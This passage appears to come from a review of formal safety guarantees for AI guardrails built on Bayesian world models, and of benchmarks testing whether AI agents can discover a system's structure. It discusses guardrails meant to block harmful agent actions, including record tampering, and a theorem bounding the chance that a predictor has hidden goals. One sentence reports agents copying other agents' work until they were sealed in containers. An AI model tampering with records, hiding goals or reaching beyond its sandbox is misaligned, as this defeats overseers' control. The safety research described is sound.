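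They also prove a weaker bound that needs no set. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. Here, that division is the same as multiplying by 2,000. The largest product in the table is 0.0009, so the bound on the probability of harm is 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The set has an advantage over an average when the data don't show which of two structures is right, as with the logistic and Monod models of the original algae culture, because the guardrail then uses the one that predicts the greater risk. Similarly, if α is small enough, the theories about harm and about recorded harm both stay in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail may be able to block even the first attempt.

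### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated bandit with ten arms. The agent knows ten features of each arm, each either zero or one. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each reward is that average plus random noise with variance 1. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average reward are therefore also the most dangerous, as the most profitable choices might be for a company whose profits conflict with safety.

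There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each of which is a theory, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them. It picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward, for up to 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of several harm limits and compared four kinds of guardrail:

| Guardrail | How it estimates harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | uses the true theory | almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
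| Posterior average | averages over all theories | no deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, generally less reward than cheating |
| Independent-data rule | takes the theory with the largest product | very cautious, although its assumptions fail here |
| Plausible set | takes the worst theory in the set | depends strongly on α |

The plausible-set guardrail rejected few actions when α was close to one, and the agent often died. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even the cheating guardrail failed at a limit of 0.1, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10 percent risk of death each will die 93 percent of the time.

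The prior of the true theory is 1/1,024, so a 5 percent failure rate requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. For larger α, the estimates were at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions, where they matter less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. In this game, the guarantee seems to require giving up most of the reward, and the settings that allow a useful agent have little or no guarantee.

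The game also can't test what happens when none of the agent's theories is correct, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same 1,024 possibilities that the agent considered. If two features had paid extra in combination, no theory would have included that bonus, and even the most pessimistic theory could have underestimated the risk of an arm with both features.

### When the true theory is missing

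Both theorems require realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. In an M-open problem, by definition, no theory on the list generates the observations, so realizability fails and the second step of the supermartingale argument no longer holds.

An appendix to the paper gives an example with a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The posterior swings between them forever. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, and heads is the harmful outcome. With equal priors and a 5 percent failure rate, α is just under 0.025. The more pessimistic theory drops out of the set whenever tails lead heads by ten or more, and the guardrail then puts the risk at 0.4 when it is 0.5. The guardrail is making this error at toss 100 in 18 percent of runs and at toss 10,000 in 46 percent. The error eventually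 occurs in every run, whereas if the theorem applied, it would occur in at most 5 percent.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 LessWrong note, argues that for a system used in open-ended settings, checking that the true theory is on the list amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. LessWrong rejected the note under its rule against text written with language models, so it carries no authority as a source, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

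The note seems largely right about open-ended settings, since nobody can tell by reading a list of theories that the truth is among them. But the reasoning isn't entirely circular. Someone who is confident that one of a thousand theories is right, without knowing which, gains something from the theorem, because they only have to list the right theory, which is easier than picking it out. The note also claims that nothing remains if the condition fails, but it leaves out a remark in the paper about the closest theories.

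People who work on these theorems concede much of the point. The plausible-set theorem is a variant of one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). That paper calls realizability infeasible in many contexts and gives no general guidance on choosing α, because the choice requires an estimate of the prior probability of the truth. In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of that paper's authors agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and describes the ambition as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

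### Settling for the closest theories

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If a single theory is closest, the guardrail's estimate eventually stays at or above the harm that theory predicts, though the actual harm may be higher. If several theories are equally close, the posterior may not settle on one of them, and even this guarantee can fail. In the coin example, the theories at 0.6 and 0.4 are tied, and the guardrail keeps returning to an estimate of 0.4, which is below both the other theory's prediction and the true risk.

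Closeness is also a poor guide to how well a theory predicts rare events. In the example with two sensors, leaving out the fog understated the risk of joint failure by a factor of twelve, but it adds only about 0.008 per observation to a theory's divergence, compared with 0.14 for the bad rain model. A theory that ignores fog but describes everyday traffic slightly better could therefore be the closest one on the list. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* suggests that, for a system that imitates a human demonstrator, if the best available approximation rarely produces some bad event, the imitator will plausibly produce it rarely too. This is a conjecture about the imitator, and it requires an approximation that is accurate about the bad event in particular.

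The closest theory can change with an agent's behaviour. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models a loop in which the agent's behaviour determines its data, the data determine which wrong theories fit best, and those theories determine its behaviour. For the simple machine, the closest straight line has a slope of 0.605 for efforts up to 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. A controller that kept to low efforts would settle on 0.605 and overestimate what the machine can do at high effort, and its data would not reveal the error.

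### Theories that cover only part of the world

A complete theory of the world has to predict everything, so it is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial theories as an open problem. Burgess and Cohen propose models that can abstain from predicting in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next prediction is about the weather. Burgess reports a proof that if the set of models contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model is active. A version of the harm bound also holds at those times, with probability 1 − δ. She had not yet proved that the bound becomes tight, so it might remain far too cautious.

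This requires considerably weaker assumptions. Experts could also audit each part separately and reuse it in other systems. But there is no guarantee when no accurate model is active, and somebody has to specify when each model applies. For example, the logistic model of the algae is fairly accurate while the nutrient supply stays the same, but a modeller has to suspect that the nutrient matters to write that down as a condition. A modeller who doesn't would leave the model active when the supply doubles, even though it would no longer be accurate.

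A theory can also be partial by leaving some probabilities open, which expresses Knightian uncertainty. The theory behind the bound of 0.02 for the two sensors is partial in this way. It assumes nothing about how the failures are related, so it is true with or without fog. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, announced an early result of this kind by Kosoy in *New paper* (2018). Her forecasts converge if the truth satisfies one of a countable set of incomplete models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first working agent based on such theories. The agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result, and it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in a test environment. So far it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

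The bound still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the partial theories must be true. A theory with fewer claims is easier to believe, but its bound is also looser. In the sensor example, the bound is four times the actual risk when there is fog.

### Narrow properties

Some supporters of world models reply that a narrow safety property needs only a narrow model. Engineers can prove that a program will finish within a certain time without predicting its inputs, or that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate. Likewise, a proof that an AI system never sends data outside an approved channel might need a model of the hardware and little else. A detailed model of the human body could show whether a drug is safe to swallow, even if an AI designed the drug using knowledge the model lacks.

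Experts may be able to check the condition for such properties, which makes this the most practical of the replies. But it gives up the general guarantee. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail against harm in any context, and a theory of harm in any context can't leave much out. Critics also doubt that many important properties are both too hard for existing engineering tools and simple enough for a narrow model. A narrow model can still have the wrong structure. The model of the two sensors left out the fog, even though it had only two components and a single property to verify.

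### A list that includes every theory

One can also try to make the list so broad that the truth has to be on it. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, does this in its safety case for Scientist AI, a planned system that would predict without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explicitly require realizability. They support this requirement by allowing every causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code, at any length. They argue that this includes every known scientific model, based on the Church–Turing thesis that a program can carry out any mechanical computation.

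*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out a difficulty with any such list. Realizability holds only if the learner can represent more than its environment contains, so it fails if the environment includes other agents as powerful as the learner. An AI system that deals with other AI systems would have this problem. A program for the other agent may exist in principle, but a learner with limited computing power couldn't use it.

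The true theory may have a tiny prior even if it is on the list. LawZero's prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰. For a 5 percent failure rate, the plausible-set guardrail would then need α below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set could hold more than 10³¹ theories. Whatever the action, at least one of them would probably rule it out.

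*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this pessimism. Its agent has a prior over all computable environments, so it can never rule out that something new will bring the worst possible reward from then on. If the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it hands control to a mentor. The performance guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true environment, and no real computer can calculate exactly with such a prior.

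The Scientist AI guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the posterior probability of harm too much. The guardrail averages this probability over theories instead of searching for the worst plausible one, so a short theory can dominate the average for a long time. Suppose that adding fog to the theory of the two sensors takes 100 more bits. At a gain of 0.008 per observation, the longer theory needs about 8,600 observations in all kinds of weather to become as probable as the shorter one. Until about then, the average stays close to the estimate from the theory without fog.

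The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different risk, that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. It bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training starts, of any group of predictors with similar training error. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, but they can't calculate either number in practice.

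LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. The paper defines danger relative to the posterior and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. If the posterior gives almost no weight to fog, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe under this definition, even if it approves a vehicle whose sensors fail together twelve times as often as predicted. The paper must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.

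## Experiments in which AI agents must find a model's structure

Every method described so far starts from structures it has been given. To test whether AI agents can supply those structures, researchers build an artificial system, hide its equations and check whether an agent finds a model that predicts the system's behavior. Ji and colleagues did this in their November 2026 benchmark, Unsatz. The name plays on "ansatz", the physicists' word for a trial form whose coefficients are worked out later.

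### How Unsatz separates structure from parameters

Unsatz has 80 hidden systems, called worlds, in 20 domains such as mechanics, chemical kinetics, ecology, networks and spectroscopy. A generator draws the equations of each world at random from a private seed, so no AI model can have seen them in training. Most worlds change over time, and many contain states that no instrument measures.

The agent starts with a short description. In an ecology world, for example, it learns that it can measure two populations and adjust a nutrient feed, and that some of the recorded signals may be meaningless. The description leaves out the equations and the number of hidden states. The agent then goes through a cycle:

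1. It buys experiments from a fixed budget. It can start a run from different populations, change the feed, add a pulse to one population, hold one population constant, or pay for a longer run. It can also buy an assay, which gives the exact value of one hidden state at one moment. In the ecology worlds an ordinary run costs one or two units and an assay 15 to 40, out of a budget of 144 to 243.
2. It writes a program that states which variables exist, how they interact and how the instruments read them. The program can leave up to 16 coefficients open.
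3. A fitter estimates the coefficients by least squares from all the data bought so far, and returns them with the remaining error. The agent cannot run code of its own.
4. It revises the program or buys more data, and eventually submits a final version.

Ji and colleagues score the final program on three groups of experiments the agent never saw. The first group starts outside the ordinary range of conditions, the second uses interventions, including some the agent could not run, and the third lasts several times longer than normal (ten times in many worlds). For each group, they divide the average prediction error by the natural spread of the signal. The agent counts as having solved the world if the largest of the three results is below 0.1. For worlds with random behaviour, they compare the predicted and true distributions instead.

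The same fitter estimates the coefficients of every program, so an agent gains little from being good at estimation. Because the hidden system is itself a program in the agent's modelling language, the researchers can diagnose a failed investigation by fitting the true structure, with its coefficients left open, to the data the agent collected. If the result passes the tests, the data were good enough and the agent's structure caused the failure. Before accepting a world, the researchers checked that its true structure would pass when fitted to a set of experiments within the agent's budget, with the fitter starting from the true coefficients.

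Nine language models each investigated all 80 worlds:

| | All worlds (80) | Change over time (36) | Also vary in space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
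| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Older search methods, pooled | 14 of 64 | 3 | 1 | 10 | not run |

The last row counts a world if any of nine older methods, such as sparse regression and symbolic regression, solved it on any of several data sets, including the one GPT had bought. The older methods matched the best agents where the task is essentially to regress outputs on inputs, but on the 48 worlds with dynamics they solved 4 and GPT solved 30. Automated search for structure has therefore improved a great deal, at least for systems of this size, but it is not fully reliable. When GPT and Claude investigated some worlds again with fresh measurement noise, about one result in five changed from success to failure or back.

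### Where the investigations failed

Of the 720 investigations, 490 failed. In 268 of these, the true structure passed the tests when the fitter estimated its coefficients from the agent's own data, starting from random values. In another 180, it passed only when the fitter started from the true coefficients. In the remaining 42, the data did not determine the coefficients well enough.

The 268 cases are clear failures of structure. The 180 are harder to interpret, because parameter fitting is not fully mechanical either. Least squares can get stuck at a poor set of coefficients even when the structure is right. In a separate check on 40 worlds, the true structure passed in 24 with the standard fitter and in only 26 with many more starts and steps. An agent could have tried the right structure, seen a bad fit and dropped it. Agents can suggest starting values to the fitter, and doing that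 well takes some understanding of the system.

A data swap supports the same conclusion without using the true program. For worlds that GPT had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted GPT's final structure to the data of agents that had failed in those worlds. It passed in 193 of 210 cases. When they fitted the failing agents' structures to GPT's data, only 11 of 197 passed, so better experiments would have helped very few of these agents. A better fitter would not have helped them either, since none of 248 failed programs passed after a much longer fit.

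To test how much of the difficulty came from hidden states, Ji and colleagues gave four agents 18 worlds a second time, with every hidden state recorded. Successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72. The same agents succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts on worlds that had no hidden states, so most of the difficulty of the 18 worlds must come from something else. Final programs with the right number of hidden states passed no more often (8 of 69) than the others (11 of 93).

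The agents usually missed the form of the interactions. In one network of twelve nodes, GPT and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections. GPT modeled the effect of each connection as tanh(d), which levels off as the difference d between the two nodes grows, while DeepSeek modeled it as proportional to d. The two forms are almost the same in ordinary runs, where the nodes start at most 0.4 apart and tanh(0.4) is 0.38. In the tests, the nodes can start 2.4 apart, and tanh(2.4) is only 0.98. GPT's error was 0.094 and DeepSeek's was 0.97.

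### A better fit and a worse model

DeepSeek's work on one ecology world shows that feedback from the fitter can mislead. Its first submission had a test error of 0.29, which was too high to pass. Its last submission reduced the error on the eight purchased runs by 76 percent, but the test error rose to 126.

The first program kept the second population b in check with the term −0.054b³, which grows quickly when the population is large. The revision replaced this with a quadratic term that depends on the feed. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation was

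db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

Below b = 0.97 the population shrinks. Above that value it grows ever faster and becomes infinite in finite time. None of the purchased runs at this feed rate went above 0.97, so the fitter had no data that could reveal the problem. The hidden test used another feed rate, at which the threshold was 1.8, and started the population at 7.3.

The agent could not have started a run at 7.3, but a single ordinary run would have refuted the revised equation. Ordinary runs in the ecology worlds can start at up to 1.25. For a run starting at 1.2 with the lowest feed rate, the equation predicts an infinite population after about four time units, half the length of a standard run. An agent could choose this run without knowing any ecology, by looking for conditions under which the model would break.

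Other agents made the same mistake in milder forms. Of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, 235 ended with a program that predicted worse than an earlier one. In only 7 of these would the agent have solved the world by keeping the earlier program. In most of the others, the earlier program was not good enough either. Although the prompt warned agents about meaningless signals, 115 of 127 final programs modelled at least one. In DeepSeek's ecology programs, every hidden state was used to reproduce a delayed copy of the second population, and none represented a resource.

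### Good predictions from different equations

In another ecology world, GPT bought assays until it had established that there were exactly two hidden resources. It then fitted both one-resource and two-resource models as data came in. Its final program was wrong about which population depletes which resource, but still passed with an error of 0.091.

This is typical of the successes. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 differ from the true program in their terms, and 25 have a different number of hidden states. Some of these differences are harmless because two formulas can describe the same behaviour, which is why Ji and colleagues score predictions. But someone who wants to prove a safety property may care about a quantity inside the model. With GPT's program, a verifier could prove that removing one population protects a resource, when the other population is the one that consumes it.

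The pass mark also applies to the average error. A program could be wrong by half of a signal's natural spread on one of eight out-of-range tests and still pass if its error on the other seven was about 0.03. Using an average is reasonable for comparing agents, but a safety proof usually has to cover the worst case.

### The right answer is always expressible

In Unsatz, the true structure can always be expressed in the language the agent writes in, so the realizability that Bengio and colleagues had to assume holds by construction. Ji and colleagues tried to express 368 named scientific models in this language, and 362 fit within its limits. Even so, an agent in Unsatz never faces a system that needs a kind of term the grammar lacks.

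The assays also give the agent a way to count hidden states that a biologist with a flask of algae doesn't have, which makes the task easier. The agent can ask for a third hidden state, receive nothing, and conclude that there are only two.

In other respects the worlds may be harder than real ones. The equations are random combinations of standard responses, and in twelve domains the generator discards any world that matches one of 300 known laws, so knowledge of real ecology or chemistry helps little. Ji and colleagues used pairs of worlds that share one mechanism to test how much relevant knowledge helps. Agents that had a correct program for the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On control worlds without the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Experience with a related system therefore seems to help considerably,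 though most attempts failed even with it.

### Searching over simulators

Unsatz ends with a single program and no statement of how certain its structure is. Other researchers have combined a similar search with Bayesian inference, so that the result is a list of programs with probabilities. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, does this for simulators without a likelihood formula:

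1. The user describes the system and the data in words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes eight simulators and a prior for the parameters of each.
2. Software discards simulators that crash. In the simpler tests, it runs each of the others 2,000 times with parameters drawn from its prior.
3. For each pair of simulators, neural networks learn to tell their outputs apart. Given the real data, they estimate how much better one simulator explains them than the other.
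4. A calculation turns these comparisons into one weight per simulator.
5. The program draws parents for the next round in proportion to the weights, and the language model writes a variation of each. It sees how the parent ranked and, for data over time, whether its predictions were too high or too low.
6. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, usually ten, or until one simulator has more than 90 percent of the weight. Another network then estimates the parameters of the leading simulators.

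The third step avoids a difficult integral. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probabilities that two simulators give to data x, averaged over their priors. The network's output f(x) is trained to minimize the average of exp(f/2) over data from the first simulator and exp(−f/2) over data from the second. For any particular x, this means minimizing

p₀(x)·exp(f/2) + p₁(x)·exp(−f/2)

Setting the derivative to zero makes the two terms equal, which gives f = log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)], the log ratio of the marginal likelihoods. The network learns this ratio from simulated examples alone.

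The separate estimates can contradict each other. For example, they might put simulator A ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of C by 1, but A ahead of C by only 1. The fourth step uses least squares to find the scores that best fit all the comparisons, which in this example are 1 for A, −⅓ for B and −⅔ for C. The size of the remaining disagreement also indicates how far to trust the estimates.

Mishra-Sharma tested the method on systems with a known answer. The first was an oscillation that decays exponentially. All ten runs found a decaying oscillation, but the decay in the winning model was exponential, Gaussian or power-law about equally often. The data stop at time 10, when the true amplitude has fallen to the level of the noise, so the three forms can fit the data similarly well and still predict different amplitudes at later times.

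The second test used epidemics. In an SIR model, susceptible people become infected and then recover with immunity. An SEIR model adds a delay before infected people can infect others, and in an SIS model recovery gives no immunity. The method chose the right family in 8 of 10 runs for SIR, 9 for SIS and 5 for SEIR. The language model included an SEIR candidate in its initial list every time, but ten noisy counts of infected people often could not distinguish a short delay from none, and the marginal likelihood then favours the simpler model. SEIR models received all of the weight in the five successes, and SIR models dominated in the five failures. This pattern seems worrying, and it resembles the false certainty that Yang and Zhu found when two models fit about equally well.

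In the third test, the language model chose priors for a fixed simulator of dark matter clumps, which slightly distort images of distant galaxies. It identified the type of clump in 14 of 18 runs, but the number of clumps was much harder to recover. One run with four images estimated 4 clumps with a standard deviation of 2, when the true average was 35. A repeat with twenty images gave 36 ± 10. Most clumps are too small to see in a few images, so the data hardly distinguish the candidates, and the one with the narrowest prior ranks first. Mishra-Sharma advises users to read such a result as a sign that they need more data. This is sensible, but a user who doesn't know the true number would have trouble recognizing that sign in an estimate of 4 ± 2.

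### ModelSMC and real data

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, which uses a similar loop based on sequential Monte Carlo. This method represents a distribution by a population of weighted guesses, which in ModelSMC are simulator programs. When a few programs hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies programs with high weights and drops those with low weights. It then keeps each program unchanged with a fixed probability, and otherwise has a language model rewrite it using its ancestors and their scores. Finally, a pretrained network estimates each program's marginal likelihood from simulations, and this estimate becomes the program's new weight.

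Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method converges on the correct posterior as the population grows, provided that the language model can propose every program that should receive weight and the likelihoods are exact. They present this as a proof of concept because the working version meets neither condition exactly. In a test with 20 fixed candidates and no language model, the true candidate made up at most about 80 percent of the population, because the test kept replacing some members at random.

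The method has also worked with real measurements. Wahl and colleagues took a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its equation for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. From measurements at five time points in each of four diets, ModelSMC found feedback equations close to the published one. This is encouraging, but the researchers had removed the mechanism and asked for a replacement, which is easier than noticing that a model lacks something. The language model may also have read the original paper. In a more open task, ModelSMC had to improve a standard model of a nerve cell using ten real recordings. In nine of ten runs, the most favoured addition was the M-type current, a slow potassium current that the standard model lacked. It is a plausible explanation for why firing slows during a long stimulus.

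It is less clear that the probabilistic machinery improves the search. A version that kept revising a single program had a better median fit than the full population in all three of the paper's main tasks. The population adds a set of weighted alternatives, but its value depends on what the weights mean.

### Probabilities within a pool of programs

Like the posteriors described earlier, these weights compare only the models on the list, and here the list keeps changing. Suppose two programs explain the data in the ratio 1 to 9, so they receive weights of 10 and 90 percent. If the language model then writes a third program that explains the data ten times better than the second, the weights become about 1, 9 and 90 percent. The second program's weight falls from 90 to about 9 percent, even though the program and the data are the same, because the first calculation set aside no probability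 for programs not yet written.

Mishra-Sharma acknowledges this and describes the procedure as an evolutionary search followed by a Bayesian comparison of the programs in the final round. A correct probability over all possible programs would need to account for how likely the language model was to write each one. Large Language Bayes does this by sampling programs independently. Here, each new program depends on the earlier ones and their scores, and nobody can calculate the probability of a particular rewrite.

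The search can also count the same data more than once. Suppose there are four programs in family A and four in family B, and each A program explains the data three times as well as each B program. Family A should get 75 percent of the probability. After resampling, A will have six of the eight places on average. If the rewritten programs fit as well as their parents and all eight have equal priors, the next round gives A 18/20, or 90 percent. Another round gives it about 96 percent, with no new data. Within the last round, the weights of individual programs are still valid relative to each other, but summing them by family can exaggerate the certainty about structure.

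*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) describes SymLang, a system that reports a ranked set of equations. A language model proposes 2,000 equations that respect physical units and known symmetries, and software scores them by fit and length. To warn the user when the ranking is fragile, SymLang repeats it on 200 resampled versions of the data and flags any equation that keeps its rank in fewer than 70 percent of them.

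In one of their examples, the equations A·sin(ωt + φ) and A₁·sin(ωt) + A₂·cos(ωt) received 49 and 48 percent of the weight. These are the same function written in two ways, so the near-equal weights did not reflect uncertainty about the system. Weakly nonlinear oscillators are a better example of structural uncertainty, because polynomial and trigonometric equations can both fit the observed motion. For a pendulum at 0.5 radians, sin(x) and x − x³/6 differ by about 0.05 percent, but at 3 radians they are 0.14 and −1.5. If an engineer were told that the data cannot separate the two, they would know to test larger swings.

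Baig and Gillani report that SymLang flagged 91 percent of the truly ambiguous systems when half of the variables were hidden. In their abstract, they say it identified ambiguity correctly in all the conditions they tested, which conflicts with that figure, so its exact performance is uncertain. The idea is sound either way, but the ranking may be stable even when every equation is missing the same mechanism.

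### Comparisons with human modellers

None of these studies had human experts search for a structure under the same conditions as the AI. Ji and colleagues compare agents only with algorithms, so it is unclear whether a good scientist with the same budget and tools would do better or worse than 48 of 80 worlds.

Published formulas allow an indirect comparison between agents and scientists. No such formulas exist for the worlds of Ji and colleagues, which are new, but Virgolin and colleagues applied a coding agent to the number of galaxies of each mass, for which astronomers have proposed several formulas. The agent tried 48 structural changes and found a formula with 19 operators that beat the best human formula, which has 23, on a score that combines accuracy and brevity. It led by 36.5 and 15.7 natural-log units on two versions of the data, though refitting the human formula would reduce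 one of these leads by 14. The agent also started from the human formulas, and an astronomer set the score and the checks for physical plausibility. The agent's formula describes how galaxy masses are distributed but does not explain how galaxies form.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with people, but on a related skill, choosing experiments in machine learning research. The AI model under test proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, then compared each model with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the computing time gets a value of 2.

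Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The frontier value has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months. These results are strong evidence that human experts are not the only ones who can choose experiments well. They are weaker evidence about whether agents can find a model's structure, mainly because of how the tasks are scored. In TasteVal, the researcher can check each attempt on validation data that resemble the final test. In Unsatz, the tests lie outside the conditions the agent has seen, as does the new situation that a safety case must cover.

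Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and scoring function in four tasks. The value for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and for Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison with experts is unfair to the models because the experts had kept their scoring function. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much scores vary between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a habit that could easily lead an agent to accept a structural change that only fits noise.

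None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result provides little evidence about whether humans have an advantage.

TasteVal also fixes the research problem in advance. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of judgment. They had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison measures agreement with researchers, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and looked for pairs on which researchers agree. Even so, it estimates that human researchers agree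 with the test's preferred answer only 77 percent of the time.

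## How far results differ when different analysts choose the model

If researchers agree on a research proposal only about three times in four, they may also build different models from the same data. Many-analysts studies measure this by giving one data set and one question to many independent teams, each of which chooses its own variables, equations and statistical tests. Because all the teams have the same data, the spread in their answers shows how much the results depend on the analyst.

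### Three studies of human teams

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 146,028 pairs of players and referees and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card double, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

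In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 71 teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams reached separate conclusions for different measures of immigration. In total, the teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times and called it untestable 12 times.

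*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared the spread between analysts' estimates with ordinary statistical error. In the study, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in European stock index futures. The "nonstandard error" is the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the width of the band containing the middle half. For the yearly change in market efficiency, it was 6.7 percentage points. The median team reported a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies an interquartile range of 1.35 × 2.5, or 3.4 points, for a normal distribution. The choice of analysis therefore produced about twice as much spread as sampling error did. If the two sources were independent and roughly normal, their combined interquartile range would be about 7.5 points, more than twice what a reader would infer from one team's paper.

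Draper complained that statisticians report their uncertainty about parameters but leave out their uncertainty about structure. The spread in the teams' results gives a measure of that omitted uncertainty. The teams underestimated the spread. It was smaller among papers that other researchers rated highly, and it shrank over several rounds of peer feedback.

### 150 AI analysts and one fund

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of Menkveld and colleagues with 150 AI agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The data were about seven billion trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. Each agent worked in a sealed container, because in trial runs without one, some agents had found and copied the others' work. For each of six properties of the market, the agent had to propose a measure,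 estimate its average change per year and test whether it had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study took roughly 27 person-years.

The agents disagreed too. The table gives the interquartile range of their estimates in percentage points per year, first for all agents and then among agents that made the same choice on the most important decision:

| Property | Range, all agents | Range, same choice | Most important decision | Variance explained |
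|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | logarithm or level | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59 (one small group: 6.98) | type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | logarithm or level | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | weighting of trades | 14% |

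The quoted spread is the gap between the best available buying and selling prices. The realized spread is roughly the part of that gap a dealer keeps after the price has moved. Price impact is how far a trade moves the price.

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents found that it rose 6.1 percent a year when they measured it in dollars but fell 4.6 percent a year when they counted shares. Both results are correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares times the price, and SPY's price nearly tripled over the decade. That growth of about 11 percent a year accounts for the whole gap. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one report would have had no sign that others disagreed.

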